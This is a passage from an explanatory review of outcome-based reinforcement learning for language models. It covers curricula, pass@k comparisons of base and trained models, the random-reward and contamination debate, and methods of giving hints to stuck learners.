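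They then changed only the training data. Half of the new graphs had five branches with five points on each route, and the other half were the original hard graphs. With this mixture, the model trained with Dr. GRPO learned to solve the hard graphs. It seems that most of the necessary skill can be learned from the smaller, five-branch graphs, since the prover that solved 65% of the hard graphs had trained only on those.

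### Why some easy graphs didn't help

Two other mixtures failed. In one, the easy graphs had only two branches, with five points on each route. The model learned to solve them, but in its written reasoning it often explored just two branches before answering, even on graphs with ten. On a two-branch graph, this strategy always includes the right branch, so exploring more could never earn a higher reward. On a ten-branch graph, it would include the right branch a fifth of the time. The model still didn't learn the hard graphs, so it probably couldn't follow their longer branches reliably either.

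In the other failed mixture, the easy graphs had five branches but only two points on each route, the centre and the tip, so the model could answer by looking up a single link in the list. It never had to follow a branch to its end and go back when it was wrong, and it showed no sign of doing this on the hard graphs. In both failed mixtures, the average training reward stopped rising at about 0.5, which is the score for solving all the easy graphs and none of the hard ones.

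A developer may not know in advance which easy tasks teach the right habit and which allow a shortcut. Prakash and Buvanesh found that the developer didn't need to know this on this task. When they trained a model on all four kinds of graph in equal proportions, it solved them all, including the hard ones. They suggest that the intermediate graphs teach whole routines, such as tracing a branch to its tip and returning to the centre. The model would then have to find the right combination of a few routines rather than the right sequence of thousands of tokens, which would make an accidental success on a hard graph much more likely. They didn't test this interpretation separately.

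The experiment tested one small model on one artificial task, and the researchers say it remains open whether the results extend to mathematics or programming. They chose not to fine-tune the model on written solutions, which might have given it its first successes. Their remedy works only if the model sometimes succeeds at the easiest tasks.

### A proof that short examples can be necessary

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. The model is a very small transformer, the type of network used in nearly all language models. It receives two separate chains of n points each, given as a list of links in any order, and a starting point on one of the chains. It then writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain. The reward is 1 if that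 chain contains the starting point, and 0 otherwise.

They show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can always give the answer in a single step. The model has to write out intermediate points, but the reward doesn't specify how. It could move straight along the chain or go back and forth for a very long time, and score almost perfectly either way.

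Under the first main theorem, if a share c of the training examples start within a fixed distance of the end, training on the final answer alone leads the model to walk straight along the chain. The probability of a forward step reaches at least 1 − ε within a training time proportional to n²/(c × ε²), even on starting points further from the end than any in training. Under the other theorem, if no example starts within some fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model's behaviour remains almost unchanged for a training time that grows exponentially with n.

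In this second case, the untrained model earns plenty of reward. There are only two possible endings, so even a model that acts at random is right about half the time. A score can carry the most information when the success rate is 50%, but here the successes are almost entirely luck.

A simplified version of their argument shows why. Suppose that at each step the model has a 90% chance of moving forward and a 10% chance of jumping to a random point, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. From two steps away, it is right 90.5% of the time, and reducing the chance of a jump to 9% raises this to 91.4%. From a hundred steps away, it will almost certainly jump at some point, so it is right 50.001% of the time. The same reduction raises this by only about 0.003 percentage points, which would take hundreds of millions of rollouts to detect. Ran-Milo and colleagues' theorem holds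 even with exact gradients, which have no sampling noise.

The proofs depend on several other simplifications. The transformer has a single layer and a linear form of attention, the mechanism that selects which parts of the input to use. Training changes only one of its two weight matrices, in infinitely small steps. The model starts with no preference for particular points but is slightly more likely to move forward than backward, which stands in for pretraining. The positive theorem also excludes training examples of intermediate length, though the researchers think only their method of proof requires this. They got similar results in experiments without most of these restrictions.

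They also tested larger models on systems of arithmetic equations, in which the model has to find the value of one variable by working through others. They measured each problem's complexity, meaning how much reasoning it required. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 52.9% on problems of complexity 15 after training only on problems that hard. Training on an even mixture of complexities from 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2%, and a mixture that stopped at 10 still gave 91.6% on the complexity-15 problems. A Qwen-style model that the researchers had pretrained on simpler problems of this type reached 43% on problems of complexity 20 after training only on those, and 85% after training on a mixture.

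The tests by Ran-Milo and colleagues are better evidence that easy examples help a great deal than that they are indispensable. The researchers describe training only on hard problems as a complete failure to generalize, but a model that solves half of them is far from the situation in their theorem, where training achieves almost nothing. In a further comparison, they kept the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest problems and the training budget the same, and easy examples still helped substantially. Training only on very easy problems also failed.

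### Why gaps in difficulty cause plateaus

Training sets usually contain problems of many difficulties, and Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analyse how progress on one level affects the next. Their model must apply L instructions in order to a starting state, and gets a reward only if the final state is right. It already knows how to carry out any single instruction, but must learn which one to apply at each step. They find that once the model has begun to pick out the right instruction, the training signal from tasks of length L is roughly proportional to

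mᴸ × (1 − m)

where m is the probability of the correct next state minus the probability of an unrelated wrong one. The first factor is the compounding of errors, which makes long tasks useless while the model is unreliable. The second shrinks as the model approaches perfection and has less left to learn. The table shows the relative strength of the signal, supposing for simplicity that m is the same at every length.

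| m | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.00002 | practically 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.066 | 0.007 | 0.00001 |
| 0.95 | 0.039 | 0.023 | 0.005 |

At first, the model can learn only from the five-step tasks. They use the same skill as the longer ones, so practising them raises m until the model can also learn from the fifteen-step tasks, and later the forty-five-step tasks. Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum, because training moves from easy tasks to hard ones even though the developer mixes them at random. If the gap between lengths is too large, the short tasks provide almost no signal by the time the model can learn from the long ones. The model then improves so slowly that its reward on the long tasks stays near zero for a long time, then rises quickly once it starts to succeed.

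They tested this prediction on multiplication, using GRPO with eight rollouts per problem. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers, it passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps. When it trained only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. They then trained it on mixtures, one with every length from three to nine digits and another with only three, six and nine. They also trained a larger Qwen model on one mixture with small gaps between lengths and one with large gaps. With small gaps, accuracy on each length began to rise soon after accuracy on the previous one, and the model made some progress even on the longest numbers. With large gaps, accuracy on the next length stayed flat for a long time, and accuracy on the longest remained at zero. The experiments therefore confirm the long plateaus more clearly than the eventual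 jump, which may need more training.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) does report such a jump, on programming puzzles in an invented language. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts at each, and ordinary GRPO made no progress. The researchers briefly gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, then returned to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of the model's programs passed every test, and then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%. With 768 rollouts per step, even a 0.5% success rate would have produced about four correct programs per step, so the model may have been learning from rare successes long before its average score rose noticeably.

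Huang and colleagues point out that their analysis varies only the length of a task. Hard problems often differ from easy ones in other ways, and may require rare skills that easy ones don't. Their model already knew every step, so the theory doesn't show that practice on easy problems could teach a model a skill it lacked altogether.

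## Does training on outcomes teach new abilities or select existing ones?

A model that fails at every attempt learns nothing from outcome rewards, so training always starts from successes the model can already produce. It may only make those rare successes common, which would be selection, or it may build up to solutions the model could not have reached before. Researchers usually try to tell these apart by giving the model many attempts at each problem before this training and seeing which problems it can solve.

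### Measuring what a model can do in many attempts

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k rollouts is correct. Suppose a trained model solves 60% of the problems in a test nine times in ten and never solves the rest. The base model it came from solves 80% of them, but each only one time in ten. The earlier formula for the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, gives these scores:

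| Attempts per problem | Trained model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 8% |
| 8 | 60% | 46% |
| 16 | 60% | 65% |
| 64 | 60% | 80% |

The trained model is far better on the first attempt, but the base model overtakes it once both have had fourteen attempts. Training made the model more reliable, but the model also lost the ability to solve a fifth of the test problems.

In practice, researchers estimate pass@k by generating more than k rollouts, counting the correct ones, and calculating the chance that k rollouts drawn at random from the full set would include at least one correct one. If two of a hundred rollouts are correct, pass@10 is 19%. This estimate depends less on luck than running exactly ten rollouts.

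Pass@k measures the range of problems a model can solve at least once in k attempts. A high score isn't always useful to a user, who, when k is 64, would still have to recognise the one correct answer among 64.

### The case for selection

The best-known evidence comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues' *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025). They compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They used Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion weights and Llama-3.1-8B for mathematics, and other Qwen-based models for programming and for problems with diagrams. The trained models solved more problems when allowed few attempts, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-weight base model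 led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, one trained model led by nearly 30 points at first but fell behind its base model as the number of attempts grew.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems |
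|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On held-out problems, most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came afterwards. Training beyond that point raised pass@1 by 3 points but lowered pass@256 by more than 4. Pass@256 doesn't always fall, though. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, pass@256 on the held-out problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, against 69.1% for the base model, and on another test all six scored slightly higher than the base model.

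The trained models also solved mostly the same problems as their base models. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved. In a test on only two problems, the researchers measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that they resembled the solutions the base model was already most likely to write.

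By contrast, a model distilled from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 solved many more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues suggest that a model trained on its own attempts rarely produces anything far from what pretraining made likely, and that when it does, the result is usually nonsense and gets no reward. A teacher's solutions can contain steps that the student would hardly ever have tried.

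### Rewards decided by a coin toss

If training mainly selects existing abilities, even a very poor reward might bring out a useful habit. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra mathematical pretraining, and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when it was rewarded for correct answers. Rewarding it only for matching answers known to be wrong raised accuracy by 24.1 points.

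Rewards assigned by coin toss contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement had to come from something already in the model. Shao and colleagues identified one such source, the model's habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning without being able to run it. Before training, 60.9% of answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of answers without it. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, even when the rewards were meaningless.

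Random rewards should push each token's probability up as often as down, but training on them still changed the model. Shao and colleagues attribute the change to GRPO's clipping, which blocks updates that would push a probability further past limits set by ε but allows updates that bring it back. Under random rewards, a token above its upper limit is therefore only pushed down, and one below its lower limit is only pushed up. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85 when ε is 0.2. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the downward correction never happens, while the upward one still can. A token at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and stays roughly between them. On balance, clipping makes the tokens the model already favours more likely.

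This helps only if the model's strongest habits are good ones. Random rewards barely improved Meta's Llama models or the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2, and sometimes made them worse. On AIME 2025, which is newer than all the models' training data, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score changed by −0.4 to +4.5 points with the weak and meaningless rewards, and true rewards did clearly better.

### Doubts about the random-reward result

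The gain also depends on the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than official or standardized evaluations did. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when properly measured. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short summary of the original work, gives the disputed starting scores as 49.4% and 64.3%. If the higher one is right, random rewards gained about 6.5 points rather than 21.4, and true rewards gained about 14. Random rewards then produced less than half the gain of true rewards, rather than nearly three quarters.

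Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat format probably caused the low starting score. The base models did much worse when the questions were wrapped in that format, and much of the apparent improvement from training came from the models adapting to it.

Researchers also suspected contamination, meaning that the test problems had been in the pretraining data. When they showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word. So the strong habits that random rewards reinforced may have included recalling memorized answers.

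To rule out memorization, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions of five or ten steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of each. With true rewards, the model improved steadily and passed the best score it had reached in 16 attempts before training. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains at most, and inverted rewards ruined its performance. The researchers conclude that contamination explains the earlier result. Contamination probably explains much of that result, but long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in other ways, and the researchers had to give partial credit for nearly correct answers because exact ones were so rare.

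*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from October, treats the question as unsettled because the studies supporting each explanation (clipping, contamination and the strength of the model) used different prompts, settings and models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds the prompt as another influence. The researchers trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. They saw the same pattern in Qwen and Llama models. Their explanation is that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which random updates then sometimes reinforce.

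The random-reward result is therefore good evidence that a model's score on a familiar test can rise a lot without the model learning from the reward. It gives no reason to think true rewards work the same way, and they clearly didn't on Wu and colleagues' fresh problems.

### Remembered answers and lucky guesses in pass@k

Contamination could also have raised the base models' scores in the comparison by Yue and colleagues. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B could complete the text of 4 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems exactly from the first 60%. A model that has partly memorized an answer may produce it given enough attempts. But the trained model started with the same memorized material, so contamination alone doesn't explain why it solved fewer problems.

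Guessing is a more serious difficulty. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts on 64% of problems. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a model that often narrowed the answer to a few dozen candidates through faulty reasoning would succeed on far more problems.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as successful only if its reasoning was also correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up as usual when only the final answer counted, but when the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. On two easier benchmarks, the difference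 was small because the base model soon found correct solutions too, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement.

A language model with 8 billion weights, a quarter of the size of the models being graded, judged the reasoning. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each solution and checked some of its verdicts by hand. Yue and colleagues had also read solutions themselves, and got a different impression. Among the hardest problems that the base model solved, they found at least one correctly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 school-level problems and 5 of 6 AIME 2024 problems. These samples are small and come from a smaller model, but they show that some of the base model's rare successes came from correct reasoning.

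Yue and colleagues also saw the same crossover in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass every unit test by guessing. Wen and colleagues cite a contrary result from *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), in which reinforcement learning improved pass@k up to 1,024 attempts and kept a lead on recent programming problems. So lucky guesses can explain part of the base models' recovery in mathematics but not the disagreement over code.

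### The case for new abilities

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training could take a model beyond what its base model can do. Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that it could, and that earlier experiments had covered only one subject and stopped before real exploration began. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's group found new patterns of reasoning after prolonged training with verifiable rewards, but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. The improvement came from training on outcomes, but the loss makes the result more mixed than the claim in the paper's full title that such training expands the boundaries of reasoning.

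Sun and colleagues ran a cleaner test, using puzzles in a programming language they invented. Without any solutions written by a teacher, reinforcement learning took the model from no successes in 128 attempts to a success rate of nearly 100%. Training temporarily used partial credit, which gave more information than a pass or fail but still depended only on the finished program.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism for results like this. Because errors compound, raising a model's success rate on each step of a five-step problem from 30% to 70% raises its success rate on the whole problem from 0.24% to 16.8%. The model can make this gain by practising only single steps.

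They tested this with four artificial algebras, including one modelled on turns of a Rubik's cube and one on knitting. The training set contained 12,800 single-operation problems, and the test set contained 800 problems that chained two to five operations. After 100 steps of GRPO, Llama, Qwen and Gemma models could solve some of the chains they had failed before. The product of a model's success rates on the separate steps predicted its success on whole chains quite well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

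Training here rewarded only exact matches with the right answer and used no worked solutions, so the gain did come from outcomes alone. But the experimenters had already divided the work into elementary operations, so the model only had to perform them more reliably and in sequence. Some individual skills also got worse during training. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the objective, which rewards a higher average even if the model gets worse at particular problems. This decline is consistent with the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found.

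In defining a new ability, they count a model as incapable of solving a problem if its success rate is below about 2.3%, because a rate that low is compatible with 128 failures in a row. A model with a 0.24% success rate counts as incapable by this definition, and would fail all 128 attempts nearly three-quarters of the time. With 1,024 attempts, though, it would succeed at least once 92% of the time, so the same model could count as capable in a study that allowed that many.

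Outside help can raise pass@k on standard mathematics benchmarks too. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used 256 attempts per problem to find the limits of each model's abilities. A teacher model then wrote solutions to ten problems that the model barely solved and ten just beyond its reach. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these solutions before continuing with GRPO, and repeated the cycle three times. Averaged over five models and three benchmarks, pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models, while ordinary training with verifiable rewards lowered it by 0.5 points.

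That difference can't be credited to outcomes alone, because the ordinary training had neither the teacher's solutions nor the selection of problems by difficulty. The comparison also doesn't show how much each contributed. Little teaching was involved, with only twenty problems per round. Cai and colleagues think the solutions give the model its first successes on problems where every attempt had failed, and the outcome reward can then make those successes reliable. Other forms of guidance may also provide those first successes.

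### Whether the two views conflict

Some of the disagreement is about words. If a problem takes ten steps and training raises the model's success rate on each step from 50% to 95%, its success rate on the whole problem rises from about 0.1% to 60%. This can correctly be called selection, because the base model would already have found the solution about once in every thousand attempts, or a new ability, because a thousand attempts are no use to someone who can't tell which one is right.

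The view that training selects existing abilities becomes less informative as the chain gets longer. With thirty steps instead of ten, the trained model still succeeds 21% of the time, while the base model would need about a billion attempts. A language model gives some probability to any text, so strictly speaking the base model could already produce every solution. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would eventually contain the right reasoning, and they rest their argument on the base model's success within 128 or 1,024 attempts.

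Researchers also have a factual disagreement about whether training raises or lowers the number of problems a model can solve within a fixed, practical number of attempts. Their choice of tasks probably explains much of it. Yue and colleagues mostly used standard benchmarks, where the base model already solved a large share of the problems within 256 attempts (96% on one benchmark), so training could add few solved problems but could lose many. Sun and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used invented tasks on which complete solutions were extremely rare, but the model could learn from simpler tasks or partial successes. Outcome training can plausibly narrow the range of a model's answers in the first case and widen it in the second.

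A developer who states a goal and lets a model keep practising can take it well beyond what it could do before, if the task can be built from steps that the model sometimes gets right. If the task needs a step that the model practically never takes, more practice is likely to make the model more reliable at what it already does, and perhaps less varied. None of these experiments shows a model learning such a step from a pass/fail score alone.

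The experiments are also small by industry standards. Wen and colleagues note that the cost of this training has kept most published studies to models of 32 billion weights or fewer. When one of the largest commercial models solves a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve, the system as a whole has produced something new, because it can't have copied the solution from anyone. But an outsider can't credit outcome rewards with that without knowing how often the base model could solve the same problem, what worked solutions and teacher models went into the training, and how many attempts and tools the final system had. Companies rarely publish this, and OpenAI did not even explain how it computed the rewards for o1.

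## Which curricula and hints help a learner that is stuck?

A model that fails every attempt at a problem can't start learning it until an attempt succeeds. The developer can switch to other problems for a while, reveal part of the solution, or have a model write easier problems. All of these need some knowledge beyond the final score, but the amount varies widely. An answer key, which lists only the correct final answers, is much easier to obtain than full written solutions or the help of a stronger model.

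### Skipping problems that teach nothing

DAPO, a training recipe that Yu and colleagues published in 2025, avoids wasting updates through dynamic sampling, which needs only the answer key. The algorithm generates a group of rollouts for each problem and discards any group in which all rollouts succeeded or all failed, because such a group adds no information to the update. It then draws more problems until the batch is full.

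This can take a lot of computation, though. With groups of eight, the algorithm has to generate about 104 rollouts for each group it keeps if the model solves the problem 1% of the time, and about a thousand if the success rate is 0.1%.

Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, object that skipping and resampling also biases training towards easier problems. Suppose the model solves half the problems 50% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. Only about 7% of the groups left after filtering come from the hard half. Plain GRPO has the same imbalance. Dynamic sampling therefore speeds up learning on problems the model sometimes solves, but it doesn't help the model start solving the others.

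Choosing problems by success rate can also go wrong if the score measures something other than ability. Fu (2026), in *Hints, Critics, and Teachers*, looked for hard problems among 52,964 mathematics questions with images. The training reward accepted answers only in a set format, and the untrained model scored 3.5%. When Fu rescored the same responses by meaning, 43.4% were correct. Selecting by the strict score would have filled the training set with problems the model could already solve but answered in the wrong format.

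### Letting the training signal choose the difficulty

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, adjust the mixture of problems during training instead of filtering each batch. The developer first sorts the problems into categories, such as five levels of difficulty. The algorithm keeps a score Q for each category, starting at zero, and picks each training problem from category c with a probability proportional to exp(Q(c)/τ). The constant τ controls how strongly the algorithm favours the highest-scoring category. After each update, the algorithm recalculates the score of each category it used:

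new Q = α × average size of the advantages + (1 − α) × old Q

The size of an advantage is its value without the plus or minus sign. Chen and colleagues use it because a larger advantage, positive or negative, generally means a larger change to the model. For pass/fail rewards and a large group, the average size is

2√(p(1 − p))

where p is the success rate. This is 1 at a success rate of 50%, 0.6 at 10% and 0.2 at 1%. With groups of only eight, the last figure falls to about 0.05. The algorithm therefore tends to choose problems that the model solves about half the time, and moves to harder ones as the model improves. In the experiments, the average difficulty did rise over training.

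Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on puzzles and mathematics. They compared their method with random sampling and a fixed easy-to-hard order. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 and on puzzles harder than any in training.

| Test | 3B: random | 3B: easy to hard | 3B: self-evolving | 7B: random | 7B: easy to hard | 7B: self-evolving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (reach a target number) | 47.9% | 32.1% | 54.2% | 56.6% | 44.2% | 55.5% |
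| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 28.5% | 32.9% | 34.5% | 32.1% | 31.1% | 35.5% |
| ARC-1D (infer a rule) | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 43.6% | 42.8% | 41.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 5.4% | 10.0% | 13.8% | 15.0% | 17.5% |

The adaptive curriculum came first on all four tests with the smaller model, but random sampling beat it on two of them with the larger one. Chen and colleagues report a 33% improvement on AIME with the smaller model, which is less than one extra problem out of 30. These results make an adaptive curriculum worth trying, particularly for a weak model, but they don't show that it reliably beats random sampling.

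The method needs an answer key and a way to group the problems. People had already graded the MATH problems by difficulty, and a program can control the difficulty of the puzzles it generates. For problems without such labels, Chen and colleagues suggest using the model's own success rate or asking a stronger model. None of this helps if the model can't solve problems in any category, because all the scores then stay at zero.

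### Whether the order of problems matters

There is only weak evidence for training language models on easy problems before hard ones, the order teachers usually use. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, March 2026) directly compared this order with a random one on two types of artificial task: arithmetic word problems, and logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. The paper defined difficulty by the reasoning a problem requires, such as its number of inference steps. Models received the same number of updates with either order and were tested on harder problems than those in training.

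In experiments on six models with between 0.6 and 9 billion weights, training on problems in easy-to-hard order had no consistent advantage. For example, Llama-3.2-1B trained on word problems of one to five steps. Its accuracy on problems of eleven or more steps rose from 3% to 27% with random order and to 28% with easy-to-hard order. Hard-to-easy schedules gave similar results.

This is consistent with the experiments in which a stuck model needed easy examples, because the models here weren't stuck. Before training, the same Llama model already solved 95% of the one-step problems and 39% of the five-step ones. A random batch therefore always contained problems it could learn from, and Huang and colleagues' implicit curriculum could then lead it to harder ones. Including problems within reach in the training set seems to matter much more than putting them first.

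Training in a fixed order of difficulty can do harm. In Chen and colleagues' Countdown experiment, working from easy to hard lowered the smaller model's accuracy on harder puzzles from 47.9% to 32.1%, and a hard-to-easy order also did badly, possibly because a fixed schedule moves to the next level at a set time even if the model hasn't learned the current one. This may not have mattered for Mordig and colleagues' models, which started with enough skill.

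### Revealing part of a solution

If the training set has no easier problems, the developer can make the hard ones easier by giving the model part of a written solution. Fu tested this on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that handles images and text. The 20,830 training problems came from a pool of problems the model had solved at most once in eight attempts. At the start of training, between 85% and 97% of the groups of attempts contained no success.

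Some rollouts began with part of a reference solution, so the model only had to continue from there. In a check before training, giving it half a solution raised its success rate from 7.2% to 34.4%. During training, Fu reduced the share of rollouts that included part of a solution from 95% to 5% over 300 steps, and used no hints in the last 200 steps.

On 800 held-out problems from the same pool, the model scored 41.0% with plain GRPO and between 51.4% and 52.4% with three versions of the hint method. Two of these versions also trained the model to reproduce the hint text, but this made no measurable difference, so the benefit apparently came from practising close to a solution rather than imitating one.

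Fu ran each method only once. Earlier repeated runs of GRPO had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so a gain of more than ten points is unlikely to be luck. On DynaMath, a separate benchmark, the three hint versions scored between 30.8% and 32.9%, compared with 27.5% for plain GRPO. That difference is less certain, although all three versions improved on plain GRPO.

In an earlier round of the same project, which used easier problems, hints were no better than plain GRPO. The share of groups with no success fell from 77% to about 30% during ordinary training. Hints therefore seem to help mainly when the model would otherwise almost never succeed.

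Fu also added guidance from a larger teacher model to GRPO, then gradually phased it out. The teacher scored each token that the smaller model wrote, which raised accuracy on the held-out problems to 49.6%. Combining this guidance with hints gave 49.4%, no better than the guidance alone. Fu's explanation is that both methods solve the same early problem of getting the model its first successes.

Even the reference solutions may have been unnecessary on these problems, because a version of PPO with a carefully designed critic reached 53.6% using only the answers. The model succeeded without help on about 3.6% of attempts, and better credit assignment could help it learn more from those successes. Better credit assignment had achieved nothing on the star graphs, where the model never succeeded.

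### Giving hints only after a whole group fails

Liao and colleagues give the model a hint only when every rollout in a group has failed. A fixed schedule for fading out hints, by contrast, gives help on problems that don't need it and may withdraw it too early from others. To create the hint, the model reads the reference solution and writes a short plan that describes the procedure. It then attempts the problem again with the plan in the prompt. If all eight new attempts fail, it writes a more detailed plan, up to a third level of detail. The model gets no hints during testing.

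The model writes the hints, but it needs a full solution to work from. This requires much more than an answer key and rules out problems that nobody has solved.

With plain GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B never solved 40.2% of the training problems during the run. Self-hinting reduced this share to 30.0%. For Qwen3-4B, which was already much better at mathematics, the share fell only from 1.3% to 1.0%. Llama needed hints on fewer problems as training continued.

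Hints worked better when the model kept writing new ones during training. In a test on very hard problems, Qwen3-4B scored lowest with one fixed hint per problem. Rotating among ten hints written in advance raised its score by 0.9 points, and writing new hints during training raised it by another 2.0. Liao and colleagues conclude that variety explains only part of the gain, and that new hints are also better suited to what the model can currently do.

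### Why success with a hint may not carry over

When hints are included in training prompts, the model learns what to write with a hint present, but users will give it problems without one. The model uses the same weights in both cases, so practice with hints usually affects how it answers without them. How much it helps depends on the hint.

In the earlier counting problem, the common mistake was to remove the multiples of 15 twice. One hint might be "check whether you have removed any number twice", and another "add back the 66 multiples of 15". Both would lead to correct answers. With the first, the model still has to do the check, which it sometimes does without prompting. With the second, it only has to add the number in the hint, and training may just make it better at following such instructions.

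Xia and colleagues measure this difference as hint reliance:

reliance = log(probability of the attempt with the hint) − log(probability of the same attempt without it)

They average this over the correct attempts and prove that

success rate without the hint ≥ success rate with the hint × exp(−average reliance)

Suppose the model thinks of the missing step 40% of the time with either hint, and always solves the counting problem once it does. If it would write the same correct solution 10% of the time without the gentle hint, the reliance is log(0.40/0.10), or about 1.4, and the formula gives an unhinted success rate of at least 10%. If it would write the solution that follows the explicit hint only 0.1% of the time without that hint, the reliance is about 6 and the lower bound falls to 0.1%.

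This inequality describes the model before the update. It shows that the model already had a reasonable probability of producing a low-reliance attempt without the hint. That makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that training on the attempt will improve performance without the hint. The guarantee is strongest for hints on problems the model could nearly solve without them.

Generating attempts with the hint and then updating the model as if the hint had never been there is not a reliable remedy. When Liao and colleagues tried this on their very hard problems, average accuracy fell from 59.2% to 56.5%. Removing the hint before the update breaks the policy gradient's assumption that the attempts come from the policy being trained.

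Xia and colleagues trained a separate model to write hints that would carry over. For each problem on which all eight attempts failed, this hint-writer reads the problem, one failed attempt and the reference solution, and produces four hints. The model being trained then makes eight attempts with each hint. The hint-writer's reward is

chance of a group with both successes and failures × exp(−reliance per token / 0.3)

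The first factor in a hint's reward is zero if all attempts with the hint succeed or all fail. The second reduces the reward if the successful attempts depend heavily on the hint. A hint that reveals the answer gets a penalty instead. The algorithm trains the problem-solving model with the best of the four hints and trains the hint-writer with all four rewards.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, always without hints. All the methods used the same 15,000 training problems.

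| Training method | Help beyond an answer key | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 17.8% | 37.8% |
| Plain GRPO | none | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | a stronger model's solutions | 8.2% | 23.2% |
| GRPO with hints from GPT-5.2 | a stronger model | 21.5% | 41.0% |
| Self-hinting | reference solutions | 23.9% | 42.3% |
| Trained hint-writer, ignoring reliance | reference solutions and a second model | 23.7% | 42.7% |
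| Trained hint-writer | reference solutions and a second model | 24.6% | 44.2% |

Hints from a much stronger model gave no improvement over plain GRPO. Liao and colleagues suspect that these hints revealed too much, because the trained models varied their responses less. Fine-tuning on complete solutions made both models worse, which they attribute to overfitting. Distillation worked much better in Yue and colleagues' comparison, so the poor fine-tuning result may be due more to the particular training set than to learning from solutions in general.

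Training the hint-writer brought little benefit over self-hinting until its reward took reliance into account, which added 0.9 points for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen. Such small differences are less reliable because both teams chose which checkpoint to report by its accuracy on the test benchmarks. Self-hinting also took 2.3 times as long to train as GRPO on Qwen, while the hint-writer took 2.6 times as long per step on Qwen and 3.8 times on Llama.

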